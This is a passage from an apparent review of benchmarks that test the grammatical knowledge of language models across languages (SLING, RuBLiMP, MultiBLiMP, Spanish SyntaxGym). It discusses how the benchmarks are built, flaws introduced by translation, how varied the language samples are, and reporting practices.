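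Song and colleagues were introducing a competing benchmark and picked this construction because its problems are especially severe, so the error rate doesn't apply to all of CLiMP. But the cause is more general. BLiMP's vocabulary lists six forms of "buy" because English verbs change for agreement and tense. Chinese verbs don't inflect, so the translation repeated the same verb. Without the duplicates, the translated vocabulary shrinks from 3,456 entries to 1,272.

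Translation caused similar trouble in Russian. CLAMS is a set of agreement tests that native speakers translated from English into several languages. Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues (2024), in *RuBLiMP*, found that the 40,100 grammatical Russian sentences in CLAMS use only 126 different words. They judged 20% of the Russian sentence pairs implausible in meaning and found that another 15% didn't isolate the rule they were supposed to test.

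### Pairs written for Chinese and Russian

SLING starts from real Chinese sentences in a treebank. Much of it tests rules that English doesn't have. In Chinese, a noun that follows a number needs a classifier, a small word that depends on the noun:

- *yi ming tielu jingcha* ("a railway policeman")
- \**yi tiao tielu jingcha*

The Chinese classifier *ming* goes with people in various occupations, while *tiao* goes with long, thin things. A program collected the classifiers that occur with each noun in the treebank, then substituted one that doesn't fit. Here the word *tielu* ("railway") comes between the classifier and its noun, which makes the test harder. A railway is long and thin, so a model that matched the classifier to the nearest noun could get this pair wrong.

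SLING is a benchmark of 38,000 pairs of Chinese sentences, divided into 38 kinds, in which one sentence of each pair is correct. Native speakers chose the correct sentence 97.1% of the time, while the 18 models tested averaged 69.7%. The best model, a Chinese BERT, scored 84.8%, higher than much larger models. A different model came first on CLiMP, another Chinese benchmark, so the choice of benchmark can change which model appears best at Chinese.

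Taktasheva and colleagues built their Russian benchmark by editing sentences from Wikipedia, news and books. Three linguists wrote the rules for the edits, which cover 45 kinds of contrast with 1,000 pairs each. One of them tests a rule of negation:

- *On nikogda ne khodit v teatr.* ("He never goes to the theatre.")
- \**On kogda-nibud' ne khodit v teatr.*

Russian requires a double negative in sentences such as "He never not goes to the theatre" (translated word for word), so a translation of the English rule for "ever" and "never" would get it wrong. Twenty linguistics students checked a sample of 2,350 sentence pairs and accepted about 94%. Models did well on word endings but worse on negation, reflexive pronouns and tense. Even the best model fell short of human readers.

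Part of that shortfall may come from how the researchers chose the sentences. They removed any sentence that seemed to have been in a model's training data, judging by the probability the model assigned to the sentence's least likely words. This lowered most models' scores, by up to 12 points. The filter may have removed memorised sentences, but the researchers acknowledge that it also tends to keep sentences with rare words.

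They also tested multilingual models on several benchmarks for each language. Scores for agreement differed between benchmarks by up to 15 points in English, 20 in Chinese and 35 in Russian. For comparison, the estimated gap between the languages with the least and the most digital support was about 26 points in the regression on 113 languages. A difference between Russian scores on one benchmark and English scores on another could therefore be due almost entirely to how people wrote the tests.

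### How to build an agreement pair automatically

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler et al., 2025) reduced this problem by using the same procedure for every language. The procedure combines the Universal Dependencies treebanks with UniMorph, a collection of tables that list words with their forms.

The program finds the subject and verb from the treebank's labels, which mark "boys" as the plural subject of "walk" and "walk" as a present-tense verb. It skips subjects joined by "and", whose number can be unclear.

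**Check that the language requires agreement.** The program goes through the treebank and estimates

P(verb is plural | noun is plural, noun comes first)

In Dutch this is 0.989, so plural subjects almost always have plural verbs. In Turkish it is only 0.161, because a plural verb is optional:

- *Oğlanlar yürüyorlar.*
- *Oğlanlar yürüyor.*

Both mean "The boys are walking", and the second pattern, with the singular verb, is more common. If the program made a pair from these, it would penalise models for correctly preferring the singular verb. It therefore tests whether the probability is above or below 0.9, and drops the rule if it is clearly below. It does this separately for each word order and each value, so it can still test Turkish verbs with singular subjects.

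**Change the verb.** The program looks up "walk" in the table of word forms:

| Base form | Form | Features |
|---|---|---|
| walk | walk | present, plural |
| walk | walks | present, third person singular |
| walk | walked | past |

It needs a verb form with the same tense and the opposite number, so it picks "walks" and produces \*"The boys walks". In English, "walked" is the same in the singular and the plural, so "The boys walked" can't become a pair.

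To balance the set, the program keeps at most 100 pairs for each combination of rule and word order. It favors unusual words and sentence shapes so that easy, common ones don't dominate.

The result is 128,321 pairs in 101 languages, all testing whether verbs or participles agree with their subjects in number, person or gender. For 14 of the languages, the treebanks were too small to confirm any of the rules. The second step also misses some conditions on agreement. For example, French participles agree with the subject after *être* but not after *avoir*, and the program doesn't distinguish between the two auxiliaries. The researchers could only make spot checks because there were so many languages.

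Of the 42 models tested, the largest versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 3 did best, both averaging 90.2%. Gemma scored 98.0% on the languages most common on the web and 78.3% on the least common. Models also made more mistakes when the correct verb form had more tokens than the incorrect one, so some apparent grammar errors may come from the tokenizer.

### What a test designed for Spanish adds

The automatic procedure treats all languages alike, so it finds only the kinds of rules its designers anticipated. In *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models*, Pérez-Mayos, Táboas García and colleagues (2021) started from SyntaxGym, an English collection of 34 test suites, and worked out what a Spanish collection should contain. They adapted 11 suites and wrote 15 new ones.

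SyntaxGym measures how unexpected a word is after the words before it:

surprisal = −log p(word | preceding words)

A model passes if the word that breaks the rule has a higher surprisal than the word that follows it. The new suites include one for the subjunctive, a set of verb forms that Spanish requires after certain expressions:

- *No creo que mañana llueva.* ("I don't think it will rain tomorrow.")
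- *Creo que mañana no lloverá.* ("I think it won't rain tomorrow.")

In Spanish, *No creo que llueva* ("I don't think it will rain") needs the subjunctive *llueva*, while *Creo que no lloverá* ("I think it won't rain") needs the ordinary future *lloverá*. Both sentences contain *creo* ("I think") and *no*, and they mean nearly the same thing. Only the position of *no* determines the verb form, so a model can't pass the test by learning that a negative word goes with the subjunctive.

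Other suites test where Spanish word order is flexible and where it isn't. *Ana compró un libro* and *Compró un libro Ana* both mean "Ana bought a book". But in a question like "What did Ana buy?", the verb must come before the subject, so *¿Qué compró Ana?* is correct and \**¿Qué Ana compró?* is not. A test that only rewarded models for preferring the most common order would miss this difference.

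The Spanish collection leaves out some of the English suites. English readers at first misread sentences like "The horse raced past the barn fell" because they take "raced" as the main verb. In Spanish the past tense and the participle have different forms, so this confusion doesn't arise. The English collection has only three suites on agreement, which is a much larger part of Spanish grammar, so Pérez-Mayos and colleagues added suites for articles, adjectives and other words that have to match a noun.

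In English, the monolingual models did better than the multilingual ones, but in Spanish, the multilingual XLM-R did better than BETO, a Spanish BERT. The comparison includes only one monolingual Spanish model, so we can't tell whether this result has anything to do with Spanish. Scores for the two languages also aren't directly comparable, because designing a test for one language results in different suites. The 11 adapted suites do provide some common ground.

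### Comparable models and artificial languages

Models for different languages also differ in size and training, a problem that better tests don't solve. The Goldfish suite comes closer to a fair comparison because its models are small, monolingual, and each trained on 1 GB of text, or on less where 1 GB wasn't available. Jumelet and colleagues tested 70 of them and found that they did significantly better than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 39 languages and worse in 7. The Goldfish models are much smaller than Llama 3, although the paper gives their size as 500 million parameters in one place and 125 million in another.

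A language's share of web text predicted how clearly Llama and Gemma preferred the right verb, but it didn't predict this for Goldfish once the analysis controlled for other factors, such as how predictable the sentence was. This suggests that the large models' weakness in rarer languages comes mostly from their training mixture, not from the grammar of those languages. Goldfish models still averaged 88.0% on the rarest languages and 95.9% on the most common. Some of the rarest had less than 1 GB of text, which could explain the gap.

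Models like these would also suit mechanistic studies, such as searching for the same circuit in an English model and a Turkish one, though such a study would still need models trained with several random seeds for each language.

Artificial languages allow even tighter control, because researchers write the grammar themselves. The reversed English that exposed the bias in parsing algorithms is a simple example. Resck and colleagues call artificial languages a promising testbed and describe work by Ri and Tsuruoka (2022), who trained models on invented languages and examined what carried over to natural ones. Such experiments can show whether one property, such as word order, is enough to change a result, but not how that property behaves in Japanese, where it occurs alongside case particles, missing subjects and other features.

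### Choosing languages for variety

The 42 languages in the suite by Acs and colleagues sound like a broad sample. The paper counts ten families, but six of these are branches of Indo-European. Counting Indo-European once leaves five:

| Family | Languages | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Indo-European | 35 | 212 |
| Uralic | 3 | 20 |
| Semitic | 2 | 8 |
| Turkic | 1 | 4 |
| Basque | 1 | 3 |

One way to measure the variety is to ask how many equally represented families would be as diverse as this. If pᵢ is the share of languages in family i, the answer is

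N = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

For these 42 languages, N is about 1.4. A sample of just five languages, one from each family, would score 5.

Related languages often share a feature because they inherited it. Spanish, Portuguese and Italian all have verbs that agree in person because Latin did, so finding the same result in all three is closer to one confirmation than to three. In 172 of the 247 tasks in Acs and colleagues' suite, the words before the target gave the probe more information about the target's grammar than the words after it. Acs and colleagues attribute this to language itself, because the models have no built-in preference for either direction. But 86% of the tasks are Indo-European, which they call an important limitation, so the pattern could equally be specific to that family. A more convincing test would count how often the pattern holds within each family and add more families whose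 verbs come last.

Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese were hard to include in tests of inflection because their treebanks had too little of the necessary annotation. Tests of inflection will always favour languages that inflect, and tests of agreement will always favour languages that have agreement. Jumelet and colleagues say that their benchmark leans strongly towards Indo-European languages, both because it tests agreement and because of the treebanks.

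The 104-language suite is more varied, and about half of its languages are from outside the Indo-European family. However, the languages that add variety often have very little data. Latin has over a million examples, while Warlpiri, an Australian language, has 128 and Akuntsu, from Brazil, has 79. Serikov and colleagues say they aimed for completeness rather than balance, and they encourage others to draw balanced samples from their set.

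Researchers can also choose languages for their grammar. Jumelet and colleagues mention work by Kryvosheieva and Levy (2025), who wrote minimal pairs for only three phenomena, each chosen for its complexity: noun classes in Swahili, subject marking in Hindi and verb agreement in Basque. Three languages chosen this way can test a claim more severely than thirty European ones.

The choice of languages depends on the claim being tested. If an attention head seems to find the subject in English, Welsh is a good test even though it is related to English, because its verb normally comes before the subject. Basque is better for testing a claim about agreement because its verbs can agree with up to three nouns. When there is no specific claim to test, language family is a convenient guide.

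### Reporting rules and incentives

The easiest improvement is to say which language a study used. Emily Bender has long urged researchers to do this even when the language is English, a practice colleagues now call the Bender Rule. Naming English doesn't make a finding more general, but reading that "BERT encodes subjects in English" can prompt readers to ask whether it does so in other languages. In interpretability research, the rule should also cover the text used to train the model and any SAE, and the examples used to label features.

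Graichen and colleagues ask researchers to report their models, methods and prompts more fully, and to give results for each grammatical phenomenon as well as the average. They also want researchers to agree on definitions of terms such as "syntactic knowledge", because studies that define them differently are hard to combine. For work across languages, they recommend shared benchmarks that go beyond translating or adapting English ones, and cite the Spanish SyntaxGym as a good example.

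Full reporting takes little effort, but building a benchmark takes months, and researchers need a reason to do it. Ruder and colleagues urge the field to combine multilingual work with interpretability, fairness and efficiency instead of treating them as separate subjects. They found that in the ACL 2021 track for resources and evaluation, which supplies other researchers with test material, 27 of 35 papers tested only English, a larger share than in the conference as a whole.

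Resck and colleagues argue that researchers need methods designed for several languages, not just new data. They surveyed studies of multilingual models and found that most use methods developed for a single language. They suggest studying how knowledge passes between languages, as well as features that English lacks, such as tone, where pitch changes the meaning of a word.

Holmström and colleagues' comparison of similarity scores partly supports this. ILO, which compares languages directly, did far better than the general-purpose CKA. But GMM dominance, which also compares languages directly, was unreliable, so a new method needs the same checks as an adapted one.

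### Breadth and depth

López-Otal and colleagues observe that a typical paper covers either one phenomenon or, if it covers several, very few languages. The benchmarks follow the same pattern:

| Benchmark | Languages | Kinds of contrast | Pairs | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLING | 1 | 38 | 38,000 | 16 native speakers |
| RuBLiMP | 1 | 45 | 45,000 | 20 linguistics students |
| MultiBLiMP | 101 | Agreement only | 128,321 | Spot checks |

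MultiBLiMP has about 1,270 minimal pairs per language on average. It can show that a model is unusually weak in a particular language, but not whether that weakness extends to negation or word order. RuBLiMP can show this, but only for Russian. Extending it to 100 languages would require linguists who know each language and people to check the results.

Researchers can use the two kinds of test in sequence. A broad benchmark is good at finding exceptions, such as a language where a model does much worse than the amount of text would predict. Researchers can then design detailed tests for that language, as they did for Spanish, and look inside the model to see what differs. This uses scarce expertise where it is most likely to change a conclusion. But the broad test may miss problems in anything it doesn't cover, so some languages should get detailed tests whatever their scores.

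These tests do not by themselves identify mechanisms. Only 19% of the studies in the syntax review used interventions, and none of the three probing suites shows whether a model uses the information that a probe can detect. MultiBLiMP's minimal pairs would need to be adapted for activation patching, even though patching also compares two nearly identical inputs. The pairs differ in the verb, as in "The boys walk" and \*"The boys walks", while patching for agreement needs inputs that differ in the subject, as in "The boy" and "The boys", so that the model should predict a different verb for each. The word-form tables could supply the other form of many nouns, but in languages like Spanish the article and adjectives would have to change too.
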